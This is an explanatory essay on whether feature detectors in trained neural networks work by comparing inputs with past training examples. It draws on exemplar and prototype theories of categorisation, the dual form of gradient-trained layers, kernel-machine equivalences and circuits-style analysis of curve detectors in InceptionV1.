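# Do feature detectors in neural networks work by comparing inputs with past examples?

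## What it would mean for a detector to compare with past examples

A feature detector is a part of a trained neural network that responds reliably to one recognisable property of the input. Image-recognition networks contain detectors for edges, curves, eyes, wheels and dog heads. These form while a program adjusts the network on a large collection of pictures, without anyone writing them by hand. Once training ends, the network runs without the pictures, and it isn't obvious how a detector recognises an eye in a new photograph. It might measure how closely the photograph resembles particular eyes in the training pictures. It might check for simpler things, such as a dark disc with something pale around it, or match the photograph against a sort of average eye. Psychologists argued for decades over much the same options for how people categorise things, and most of the vocabulary for describing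 these options comes from them.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units, or artificial neurons, in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more number, the bias. If the total is negative the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the total. That last step goes by the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit":

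output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image-recognition network InceptionV1 unit by unit. They report that it builds a dog-head detector from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. An eye detector is a convenient running example because an eye is more complex than raw pixels but simpler than a whole animal.

Suppose an eye detector has four inputs, from units that respond to a dark disc, a pale surround, a curved edge above, and a straight edge. Its weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and −1, and its bias is −1.2. A patch with an eye in it produces inputs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 1.95, and adding the bias gives an output of 0.75. A patch of window frame produces inputs of 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0, the bias takes it to −1.2, and the unit outputs 0.

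Real detectors often respond to more than one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues found one unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so they allow a feature to be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several units in a layer.

The weights start out random and are adjusted by gradient descent. A program feeds in a training picture, compares the network's output with the right answer, and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. The change to a single unit's weights is the list of inputs the unit received on that picture, multiplied by one number that reflects how far and in which direction the unit's total should move. If a picture strongly activates the dark-disc input and the eye detector should have responded more,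 the weight on "dark disc" goes up. After many such changes the program stops, and any information that remains about the training pictures is in the weights and biases.

The calculation that produced 0.75 uses no past picture, so it sounds odd to say that the unit compares its input with examples. But the idea is hard to dismiss, because each nudge to the unit's weights during training was a scaled copy of the input the unit received from a training picture.

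### Three accounts of a category

By the 1970s, psychology's classical view of categories looked wrong for most everyday categories. On that view, a category has defining features, each necessary and all together sufficient, so every member is as good a member as any other. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reviews evidence that people are quicker to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is a typical member, and that they rely on features that are common in the category but not required, such as flight in birds (penguins can't fly). The idea of a rule remains in a looser form, as a test on one or a few features that happens to fit the examples a person has met.

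Prototype theory, which Michael Posner and Steven Keele proposed in 1968, holds that people form an impression of a category's average and judge new items by their closeness to it, rather than by a rule. Two findings made the theory attractive. People classify the average pattern, which they have never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on. After several days, their accuracy also falls more on the training patterns than on the average.

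Medin and Schaffer argued that neither finding requires a stored summary. In their account, people judge a new item using only stored individual examples, and the item acts as a cue that retrieves the ones most like it. People do well on the unseen average because it resembles many stored examples. Medin and Schaffer allowed that people may have summary knowledge of categories, but denied that it drives these judgments. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, their model fitted the results better than models that add up evidence feature by feature, including prototype models.

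The theory depends heavily on how similarities combine. Medin and Schaffer multiply them. A difference in colour contributes a factor between 0 and 1, and a difference in shape contributes another. One serious mismatch can therefore make the overall similarity low even when two items match in most other respects. Their example is a shop mannequin, which resembles a person in nearly every respect but which nobody mistakes for one. Multiplication also favours one close match over two moderate ones. If each mismatch contributes a factor s, a new item that differs from one stored example in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of s + s³, while an item that differs from both in two features has 2s². The first total is larger by s(1 − s)², which is positive whenever s is strictly between 0 and 1. An average of the stored examples loses this information, because it doesn't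 record whether they were close to it or far from it on either side.

In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the scheme to features that vary by degree, in what he called the generalized context model. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, take it as the standard exemplar model. In its simplest version the distance d between two items is the sum of their differences on each feature, with each difference weighted by the share of attention that the feature receives. Similarity is exp(−c·d), where c sets how steeply similarity falls with distance. Then:

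P(eye) = (sum of exp(−c·d) over stored eyes) ÷ (sum of exp(−c·d) over all stored items)

The full formula also has terms for a person's bias towards one answer and for how often each example occurred. These terms cancel when there is no bias and every example appears equally often. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the formula still multiplies similarities, as Medin and Schaffer's does.

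This example applies the formula to invented numbers. Each image patch has two features, how round its dark centre is and how much white surrounds it. Memory holds four patches, two of eyes and two of other things. The new patch shows a human eye from the side, with roundness 2 and white 6. Each feature gets half the attention and c is 2, so c·d is the sum of the differences in roundness and white.

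| Stored patch | Roundness | White | c·d from the new patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's eye | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Human eye, from the front | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.1353 |
| Nostril | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| Keyhole | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.0183 |

The values for the eyes add up to about 0.1357 and those for the other two patches to 0.0208, so the probability of "eye" is 87%. Nearly all of that probability comes from one stored picture, the human eye seen from the front.

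A prototype model stores only the average eye and the average non-eye. Averaging the dog's eye with the human's gives an eye with roundness 4 and white 3, which isn't much like either. The average non-eye has roundness 1 and white 2. The new patch is equally far from both averages (the differences add up to 5 each time), so the same formula with averages in place of examples gives 50%.

A rule-based learner looks for the fewest features that fit. No single cut-off on the amount of white works, since the eyes score 0 and 6 and the other patches score in between. Roundness works on its own because the eyes score 4 and the non-eyes score 1, so a cut-off halfway, at 2.5, sorts all four correctly. The side-on eye scores 2 for roundness, so the rule rejects it.

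These numbers were chosen to make the accounts disagree. For an ordinary eye, with roundness 4 and white 3, all three favour "eye". The disagreement also depends on the settings. With all the attention on roundness, the exemplar formula gives the side-on eye only a 12% probability of being called "eye", and raising c to 5 as well lowers that to below 1%. The model still stores four individual pictures and sums the similarities to them, but its answer for this input is then almost the same as the rule's.

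### A network made of exemplars

*ALCOVE*, by the psychologist John Kruschke, describes a network from the early 1990s that clearly does compare inputs with past examples. The network implements Nosofsky's formula and adds learning. It has one input node for each perceptual dimension, with an adjustable attention strength. The next layer has one hidden node for every training example, placed at that example's position in the space of possible inputs. Each hidden node outputs the similarity between the current input and its own example. Each category has a node that adds up the hidden outputs after multiplying each by a positive or negative association weight, and another formula converts the category totals into response probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts the attention strengths and association weights, but the hidden nodes stay where they are.

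Such a network, trained on the four patches above, has one hidden node each for the dog's eye, the human eye, the nostril and the keyhole. A fifth training patch would add a fifth node. Each node's position encodes the features of its example. If a node is deleted, its example stops contributing, although the remaining association weights still reflect some of its influence because gradient descent tuned them while the node was present.

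An ordinary image-recognition network has no obvious counterpart to this. It has the same number of units whether it trains on a thousand pictures or a million, and each picture can alter the weights of a large share of them. The units also respond differently. A hidden node in ALCOVE responds most strongly to its own example and less strongly when the input differs from it in any direction. A ReLU unit has no such peak, because scaling up an input that already excites it keeps increasing the weighted sum. These differences don't prove that ordinary networks lack stored examples, but any they do have must take a less obvious form than one node per example.

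Kruschke's network also shows that a model based on exemplars can look as if it has learned a rule. When four stimuli sit at the corners of a square, with the left pair in one category and the right pair in the other, the network learns to stretch the horizontal dimension and shrink the vertical one, which is close to learning that only horizontal position matters. It can't stretch or shrink along a diagonal, and people also tend to take longer to learn categories with a diagonal boundary. In another simulation, most of the training items followed a one-threshold rule, and two were exceptions that appeared four times as often. The network did better on the exceptions at first. Later, as its attention to the irrelevant dimension fell, it did better on the rule-following items, a pattern that a casual observer would attribute to finding the rule. Kruschke offered this as a provocative demonstration,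 since experiments with people were still under way.

He also tried a version with the hidden nodes scattered over the input space instead of placed at the training examples. It fitted human data well in some situations too, though he thought the exemplar version had advantages. So a good fit to behaviour is rather weak evidence about what a system has stored.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The eye detector works by comparing the input with past examples" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about it tend to switch from one meaning to another.

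The historical claim, that past examples shaped the weights, is true of any trained network by definition. It doesn't favour exemplars over their rivals, because the average eye and the roundness cut-off in the worked example came from the same four pictures. The dispute is about the other three claims.

The algebraic claim is that the detector's response can be rewritten as a sum of similarities between the current input and past inputs. For a trained layer such a rewriting exists, under the name of the dual form. The difficulty is what to conclude from it, and even a simple prototype matcher shows why. Let a unit's weights be the average of n past inputs, and let similarity be the plain sum of products that a unit computes anyway. The unit's weighted sum is then exactly equal to the average of its similarities to the n inputs taken one by one. So the algebraic claim holds for a unit that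 retains nothing except an average. (With Nosofsky's exponential the equality breaks, which is how the worked example could give 87% and 50% for the same patch.)

The stronger, mechanistic claim requires that the network contain separable traces of individual examples and draw on them when it processes a new input. The clearest example of such a system comes from memory research. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) describes MINERVA 2, a simulated memory in which every experience leaves its own trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue. The memory then returns their summed content, so abstract knowledge appears only at retrieval.

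ALCOVE gives each example its own node, but a network can keep examples separable without doing this. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* describes a network modelled on the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. One of the network's pathways keeps activity sparse, so that few units are active at a time and different examples produce distinct patterns. This lets it record particular examples faithfully. If eye detectors in image networks stored exemplars, the storage would probably look more like this than like ALCOVE's one node per example.

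The behavioural claim is that the network generalises to new inputs as an exemplar model would, whatever its internal mechanism. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) defines a rule-based learner as one that uses the minimal features that support the category boundary, and an exemplar-based learner as one that relies on overall similarity and so uses many or all of the features. Real learners can fall anywhere between. In the paper's example, a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. A rule-based learner answers "dax", because colour alone accounts for all three labels and shape doesn't. An exemplar-based learner has little reason to prefer either label, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and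 its shape with one of the feps. An experimenter can run this test on any system without examining its internals.

Neither the behavioural claim nor the mechanistic claim implies the other. Ashby and Rosedahl built a model of human category learning that makes the same quantitative predictions as Nosofsky's but stores no examples. It has a large array of sensory units, each tuned to a different stimulus and responding more weakly to similar ones. These units connect to one output unit per category, and training changes only the strengths of those connections.

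A model can add up an input's similarities to past examples during training, before the input appears. In the four-patch example, one sensory unit is tuned to the side-on human eye. During training, the front-view human eye activated that unit at 0.1353 and the dog's eye at 0.0003, and each time the unit's connection to "eye" grew in proportion. By the end, that connection is about 0.1357, and the unit's connection to "not eye", formed the same way, is 0.0208. When the side-on eye appears, the model uses only these two numbers to arrive at 87% for "eye". It doesn't look up any past examples, and the eyes that contributed to the 0.1357 can't be recovered from it, since countless other sets of pictures would have produced the same figure. The exact equivalence to comparing with stored examples requires some idealised conditions, including a separate sensory unit for every distinguishable stimulus.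 Even so, it shows that a model can behave exactly as if it were comparing inputs with stored examples without having kept any.

Ashby and Rosedahl had neuroscientific reasons for wanting such a model. Most studies of people with amnesia find that they learn new categories normally. In one study, a patient with no explicit memory of the first day's session began the second day performing slightly better than a healthy participant. These findings are hard to reconcile with any theory in which people categorise using the kind of memory that amnesia destroys.

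Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, supply the opposite case. Earlier in 2026 Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning had reported that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, begins to separate certain classes of verb about 50 training steps before it picks up the quirks of individual verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that abstraction comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that can't abstract: each verb's statistics come only from that verb's own occurrences, and nothing passes between verbs. The outcome depended on how strongly the learner smoothed its early observations. With light smoothing, individual quirks came first in about 98% of runs or more. With the heaviest smoothing they tried, class differences came first in 70%, the same order that Jian and Manning had found in GPT-2. (These learners keep a running tally for each verb,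 not a record of each occurrence, so they memorise items more than exemplars in the strict sense. The point about inferring storage from behaviour stands.)

Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest, more radically, that the contrast between examples and abstractions may be ill-defined for networks that spread what they learn over many shared weights. What such a network learns about the verb "give" consists partly of what "give" has in common with "sell", so there may be no boundary between knowledge of the verb and knowledge of its class. They may well be right, but this would affect only the mechanistic claim. That claim requires traces of past examples that somebody could in principle tell apart, so it is false of any network whose weights contain no such traces. The behavioural claim is unaffected because the green circle gets the same answer however the weights store what the network learned,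 and the algebraic claim is unaffected because it is a matter of mathematics.

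## The view that trained weights are stored examples

Each training step adds a scaled copy of a unit's inputs to its weights, so the trained weights are the random starting values plus the sum of those copies. On the exemplar view, this sum is a store of past examples, and applying the weights to a new picture compares the picture with all of them at once. The algebra is short and exact for a single layer. Extending it to a whole network is harder, and the best-known result is an approximation.

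### The dual form

Before the bias and ReLU are applied, a unit's weighted sum is the dot product w · x of its weights w and its inputs x. Each weight affects this sum in proportion to its input, so a training step changes the weights by a multiple of the inputs.

The error signal, eₜ, scales the inputs xₜ at training step t. It is positive if a higher total would have reduced the loss and negative if a lower total would have. It also includes the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

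new weights = old weights + eₜxₜ

Starting from weights w₀, n such steps give

wₙ = w₀ + e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so for any new input x

wₙ · x = w₀ · x + e₁(x₁ · x) + e₂(x₂ · x) + … + eₙ(xₙ · x)

The left-hand side is the calculation a network performs when it runs. The right-hand side, the dual form, gives the same number without using the final weights. It takes the dot product of the new input with each training input, which is a rough measure of similarity because it is large when both are high in the same places. It then multiplies each dot product by the error signal from the training step that used that input, and adds the results to the response of the untrained unit.

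A toy detector with two inputs, "dark disc" and "pale surround", illustrates both routes. Its weights start at (0, 0). The first training patch is (1, 0), a disc with no surround, and the second is (0, 1), a surround with no disc. If the error signal is +1 each time, the weights become (1, 0) and then (1, 1). For a test patch of (1, 0.5), the ordinary calculation is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. By the dual route, the test patch has a similarity of 1 to the first training patch and 0.5 to the second. Multiplying each similarity by its error signal of 1 and adding the results also gives 1.5.

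Error signals can also be negative. If the detector wrongly responded to a window frame during training, the window frame enters the sum with a minus sign, which lowers the total for inputs that resemble it. The same sum covers the bias, which behaves like a weight on an extra input that is always 1. ReLU acts on the total, so its output is the same whether the total is computed from the weights or from the stored examples.

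The "examples" in this formula are pictures only in the first layer. An eye detector several layers up receives the outputs of other detectors, so each of its entries lists how strongly those detectors responded at one moment in training, when they were only partly trained themselves. A picture that appears ten times during training adds ten entries, probably all different. Units that receive the same inputs share the same entries and similarities, so an eye detector differs from the wheel detector next to it only in its random starting weights and its error signals.

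The mathematics goes back to *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr, 1964), and textbooks have long presented it for the perceptron, an early network with a single layer of trained weights. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) applied it to the layers of modern deep networks. They claimed no new theorem, but described the mathematics in new terms borrowed from the attention mechanism in language models. Each training input is a "key", its error signal is that key's "value", and the current input is a "query" that retrieves a mixture of values, weighted by how well it matches each key.

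### The sums in a trained network

Irie and colleagues say they were the first to study deep networks in this form. Earlier researchers probably avoided it because it requires storing every input to every layer throughout training. Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units, and so three layers of weights, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used ordinary gradient descent for 3,000 steps with 128 images per step, so each layer's dual form has 384,000 entries. The network classified 97% of the test digits correctly.

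For each test digit, they calculated its similarity to every entry, added up the similarities for each digit class, and checked whether the class with the largest total matched the network's prediction.

| Layer of weights | Largest total matches the output, when the network is right | Largest total matches the output, when the network is wrong | Largest total is the true class, when the network is wrong |
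|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

The middle column is perhaps the best evidence here for the exemplar view. When the network makes a mistake, the summed similarities match its wrong answer about half the time or more, and match the correct answer much less often. With ten classes, guessing would match the network's output about 10% of the time.

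These figures can fall short of 100% even though the dual form is exact, because the totals leave out the error signals that the dual form includes. Irie and colleagues also tried weighting each similarity by the size of its error vector and found no consistent pattern, presumably because size ignores sign. A more serious caveat is that the 75% in the first layer would be the same if the network had never been trained. The inputs there are raw pixels, so the figure reflects how much the ink of one digit overlaps with the ink of others. By the last layer the figure is about ten points higher. The totals also can't distinguish one detector from another, because all the units in a layer share them.

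The closest matches were often from the wrong class. For one test picture of a 6, which the network classified correctly, some training pictures of 0 scored at least as high as the best-matching 6s. One particular 0 was repeatedly among the top three matches in different settings, probably because its ink overlaps with that of many other digits. The 6s came out ahead only when all the similarities were added up. With plain dot products, many moderate matches can outweigh a few strong ones, whereas the exponential in the four-patch example's exemplar model gave nearly all the weight to one close match.

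The kind of similarity also changes from layer to layer. Irie and colleagues trained another network jointly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The two collections shared the same ten output labels, so an ankle boot and a handwritten 9 both had label 9. For a test picture of an ankle boot, the best matches in the first layer were mostly other ankle boots. In the last layer, the top three included handwritten digits, one of them a 9. A boot doesn't look much like a 9, but the last layer has to give both the same label.

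Irie and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, on about two million words of Wikipedia. They then gave it a sentence about the "principal" role of a warship. The three best matches in the training text were at the words "main", "secondary" and "primary", in sentences that began the same way and came from articles about warships. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone's "first" hit song has a similar structure but wasn't among the top matches, so the layer was matching on more than grammar. The examples were hand-picked, and the model was tiny. The researchers estimated that storing the entries for one self-attention layer of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would take about 14 petabytes.

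### Forgetting without erasing

Plain gradient descent never removes an entry from the sum. This seems to conflict with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill when they train on a new one. Irie and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits (MNIST) for 3,000 steps and then on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) for another 3,000. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, while its accuracy on clothing reached 85%.

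All the digit entries were still in the sum with their original error signals. Removing the clothing entries would leave exactly the weights the network had before training on clothing, and its accuracy on digits would return to 97%. An ordinary network cannot remove them, so they interfere. In one case the network labelled a clear handwritten 1 as a 3, which is the label for "dress" in the clothing set. Dresses are also tall and narrow, and they had become the dominant match by the last layer.

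Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, extend this idea to people and animals. They propose that the hippocampus holds something like keys, the neocortex holds the content, and most forgetting is a failure to find a memory that is still there. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which people learned to associate words with locations. Over time, people recalled fewer locations, but the ones they recalled were as accurate as before. That is easier to explain if memories become inaccessible than if they gradually blur.

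Gershman and colleagues simulated a network with one hidden layer of 64 units that learned to tell 0s from 1s, then T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. It could fall below 50% because the network could also answer with an item of clothing. When they multiplied all the entries from the digit phase by a number greater than 1, the network could classify the digits again without further training. They compare this to experiments in which neuroscientists used light to reactivate apparently lost memories in animals with amnesia, but call the connections speculative.

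The recovery doesn't depend on separate traces of individual digits, because the digit entries add up to the difference between the weights before and after the digit phase. Anyone who had saved the weights at those two points could produce the same recovery without a record of any digit. The simulation therefore supports the idea that a whole phase of training can persist under later interference, but it doesn't show whether particular examples do.

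Other researchers have also come to view weights as memory. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a linear layer trained by gradient descent as an associative memory that links each data point to its error signal, which measures how surprising the data point was. It treats momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent that carries part of each step into the next, as a second memory that stores past gradients.

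### From one layer to the whole network

The dual form applies to one layer at a time. It relates an eye detector's response to the lists of inputs the detector received in training, but it doesn't explain how earlier layers turned pictures into those lists. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives a formula for the entire network. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system that keeps training examples and predicts from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to them.

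To get there, Domingos needed a different measure of similarity. Let y(x) be the network's output for picture x. The gradient ∇y(x) is a list with one number for every weight in the network, each giving how fast the output for x would change if that weight changed. A training step on another picture xᵢ moves the weights in proportion to ∇y(xᵢ). If the step is small, it changes the output for x in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Two pictures therefore count as similar, at a given moment in training, if the changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other. Adding up this similarity along the whole path that the weights take through training gives the path kernel:

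K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The final output is then a sum over the m training pictures:

y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here b is the output of the untrained network for x. Each coefficient aᵢ takes the place of the error signals. It is the negative of the average rate at which the loss on picture xᵢ changed with the output, weighted toward the moments in training when xᵢ and x had similar gradients. For a single linear unit, ∇y(x) is x, so the path kernel reduces to a dot product, as in the dual form.

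Inputs can be similar in this sense without looking alike. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave. Its peaks may be any distance apart, but a model of the wave has similar gradients at all of them, so they count as similar. In the same way, a human eye and a dog's eye could be similar for a network even if few of their pixels match.

Domingos concludes that the weights of a deep network are effectively a "superposition of the training examples", with each example represented by its gradient. Running the network compares a new input with all of them at once, and the computation required doesn't grow with the number of examples. If that is right, it would help explain why networks sometimes reproduce whole training items, and why their performance can drop sharply on inputs unlike the training data. He also concludes that the result casts doubt on the common belief that deep learning discovers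 new representations. In his account, gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture already provides.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument, because the gradients depend on the weights, so the measure of similarity changes as the network learns. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, tracked this change in small experiments and found that the kernel came to reflect the classes the network was learning. They keep the idea of a memory searched by similarity, but training partly determines what counts as similar. A defender of the exemplar view can accept this, since psychological exemplar models also learn how much attention to pay to each feature.

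### How good the approximation is

The word "approximately" in Domingos's title refers to two differences from a true kernel machine. First, the coefficients aᵢ depend on the new input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed in advance. Second, the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos thought this approximation reasonable because learning rates have to be small anyway, for example 0.001.

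The formula for small steps can be inaccurate for finite steps, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the output is w², and a training step moves w from 1 to 0.5. The output falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −0.75. The gradient at the start of the step is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−0.5) = −1. But the gradient shrinks during the step. Its average is 1.5, and 1.5 × (−0.5) gives the correct −0.75.

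In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) used this correction to remove the approximation. They hold the gradients for the training pictures fixed during each step, since those determined how the weights changed, and average the gradient for the new picture along the step. The result reproduces the trained network exactly, with a separate kernel machine for each training step. These combine into one under some conditions, which a common type of classifier meets. They also found that earlier versions of the formula had significant errors because the steps people use in practice aren't small enough to ignore.

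Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to common optimisers, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Their version describes the average output over many random orderings of the data, with an error proportional to the learning rate. A follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), breaks that error into parts. One part reweights each training example according to how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and another comes from the random choice of examples at each step. The proofs assume smooth units, which excludes ReLU and therefore many image networks. The layer-by-layer dual form does not require smooth units.

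### Larger models

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact version to AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. Their decomposition also covers activity inside a network, so in principle it can express the response of one hidden eye detector as a sum of contributions from training examples. They tested it on two small image classifiers and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. When they calculated the average gradient along each training step from 100 points, the decomposition reproduced every classification decision of all three networks. With only 10 points, agreement for the transformer fell to 75%.

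AdamW also uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so the decomposition needs an extra term that doesn't come from any training example. Weight decay also makes the older contributions a little smaller with each step, which qualifies the idea that nothing leaves the sum.

The transformer was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised the sums in its training set, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on them by about step 800 while failing on almost all others. By step 1,939 it also got every unseen sum right. Eichin and colleagues looked at how each training sum influenced each prediction over this period. Every training sum affected predictions broadly throughout, but after the memorisation phase the influences began to follow a repeating pattern that depended on the answers, as though the network had arranged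 the 113 possible answers in a circle. The network had learned the general structure of the problem, and its output was still exactly a sum over training examples (plus the starting and decay terms). These two descriptions are compatible because the general structure shows up in which examples count as similar.

They then applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. For each of 37 copies saved at different points in training, they simulated a single training step on 3,072 stretches of text. The decomposition reproduced the resulting changes in loss with an average error less than a thousandth the size of the average change, which was about −0.0006. To keep the computation manageable, they added the texts' gradients together before comparing them with anything, so the results show which parts of the model were responsible for the improvement at each stage,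 but not which texts. They did use the scores on small image networks to predict the effect of particular training examples, but the results were poor, as were those of established data-tracing methods.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looks at individual texts used to train another language model, Pythia-1.4B. It reports how far the update from each of 1,000 sampled texts per interval moved the model towards its final weights. For most of the first 70,000 steps or so, only 0–1% of the texts moved the model away from those weights. Near the end of training, 8–10% did. If the weights are a superposition of examples, that superposition includes a noticeable number of late examples whose updates moved the model away from its final weights.

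### Networks that keep every example

Because the dual form uses a plain dot product, its sum reduces to one fixed-size list of weights. Irie and colleagues pointed out that a different similarity measure might make better use of the stored entries. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) built networks that use such measures in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*. One version uses a similarity that falls off exponentially with the squared distance between two inputs, much like the hidden nodes in ALCOVE. No fixed list of weights can reproduce such a sum, so each layer must store a key and a value for every training input it receives. Another version uses a modified form of transformer attention.

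After a single pass through CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, these growing networks were more accurate than all the fixed-size networks in the comparison. In a vision transformer, replacing one type of layer with the growing kind raised accuracy after one pass from 48.4% to 54.4%. With longer training, fixed-size networks with the best optimisers caught up on CIFAR-10, and one of them did better than the growing networks on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

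Schlegel and colleagues also tested whether the steeper similarity mattered. When they replaced the exponential in a trained growing network's similarity function with a linear approximation, the network's performance dropped severely. This network therefore depended on treating close matches differently from moderate ones, which an ordinary layer can't do with its dot products.

Storing every training input takes more memory as the number of inputs grows. A hybrid method limits this growth by adding an entry only when a new input is sufficiently different from the ones already stored, and otherwise adjusting the existing entries by gradient descent. It performed about as well as storing every input, at a small fraction of the size. But the hybrid's entries change during training, so they gradually stop being records of particular inputs.

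## The view that detectors are assembled from simpler features

An ordinary network processes a new picture using only its finished weights, with no list of stored examples to consult. The circuits account, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and other researchers at OpenAI set out in 2020 and 2021, tries to explain detectors from those weights alone. On this account, an eye detector responds because simpler detectors in the previous layer have responded to the parts of an eye in the right places. Training produced the weights, but explaining why the detector responded to a certain photograph doesn't require knowing which pictures it was trained on.

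### Reading the weights

Olah and colleagues claim that features are the basic parts of a neural network and that weights join them into circuits. In their view, a person who understands the features can tell from a circuit's weights what the circuit computes. They also suspect that similar features and circuits arise in different networks. They call these claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly, knowing that some might turn out to be wrong.

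A weight means little until we know what the units it connects respond to. Suppose unit 12 feeds unit 40 with a weight of 0.8. If unit 12 responds to wheels and unit 40 to cars, the weight means that a wheel counts as evidence for a car. In his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore said that we must understand the units correctly before we can understand the weights between them, and he called neither step easy.

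The position of each part matters too. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each unit, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. Each time, the unit receives a small patch of the previous layer's output, with a separate weight for each place in the patch. For a five-by-five patch, the connection from one earlier detector to one later detector is a grid of 25 weights. In a middle layer, Olah and colleagues found a car detector whose weights favour car windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom.

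### From edges to curves

The best-understood case is a set of ten curve detectors in the network's fifth layer, called 3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different angle. The detectors formed as the network learned to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds, without anyone training it to find curves.

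Most units in the first layer respond to colour contrasts or to edges at a particular angle. Some units in the second layer combine edge detectors that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The third layer has detectors for short lines and tiny curves, and the fourth has better line detectors and "early curve" detectors. The detectors in 3b take their main inputs from these line and early curve detectors.

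When an early curve detector and a 3b detector prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in the 5×5 grid between them lie along a curve, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. A small piece of curve at that angle raises the 3b detector's total wherever it appears along the curve. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the curve, so pieces that bend the wrong way lower the total.

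For a smaller example with invented weights, suppose an arch detector has a 3×3 grid of weights from an early detector for little arches. The weights are 0.5 at the top centre and at both ends of the middle row, and −0.2 in the other six places. The bias is −0.5. A single clean arch activates the early detector at 1 in the three positive places and nowhere else, so the total is 1.5 and the output after the bias is 1. A fish-scale pattern, which has little arches everywhere, activates it at 1 in all nine places, so the total is only 0.3 and the output after the bias is 0. The arch detector therefore responds to a curve that stands out from its surroundings, but not to the same three pieces of curve within a repeating pattern.

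The ten detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another, and so are the weights that feed them. As a curve rotates, one detector's response fades while the next one's grows. The ten cover the range of angles unevenly, with two large gaps that some "double curve" units help fill by responding to curves at two quite different angles.

Later layers use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One unit in the next layer seems to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, judging by the photographs that strongly excite it. It had looked like another curve detector, but that description left its extra responses at two other angles unexplained.

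The detectors also respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, an effect the researchers call "combing". This might be a trace of the training pictures, since many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. It might equally be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector from the simpler features available. Neither explanation is clearly better supported. Even the first would not show that the detector stores examples, because the statistics of the training pictures could also shape an average or a rule.

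### Testing one unit

A plausible explanation of the weights could still be wrong, so the researchers tested the curve detectors in several other ways. They used only one unit, 3b:379, for the tests that took a lot of manual work.

Feature visualisation generates an image for a unit, rather than finding an existing one, by repeatedly changing pixels in whichever direction raises the unit's output. For the curve detectors this always produced curves, even when the program also rewarded variety among the images. The method gives causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to increase the response. Photographs alone can mislead, since many of those that most excite 3b:379 show clocks, and a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects clocks.

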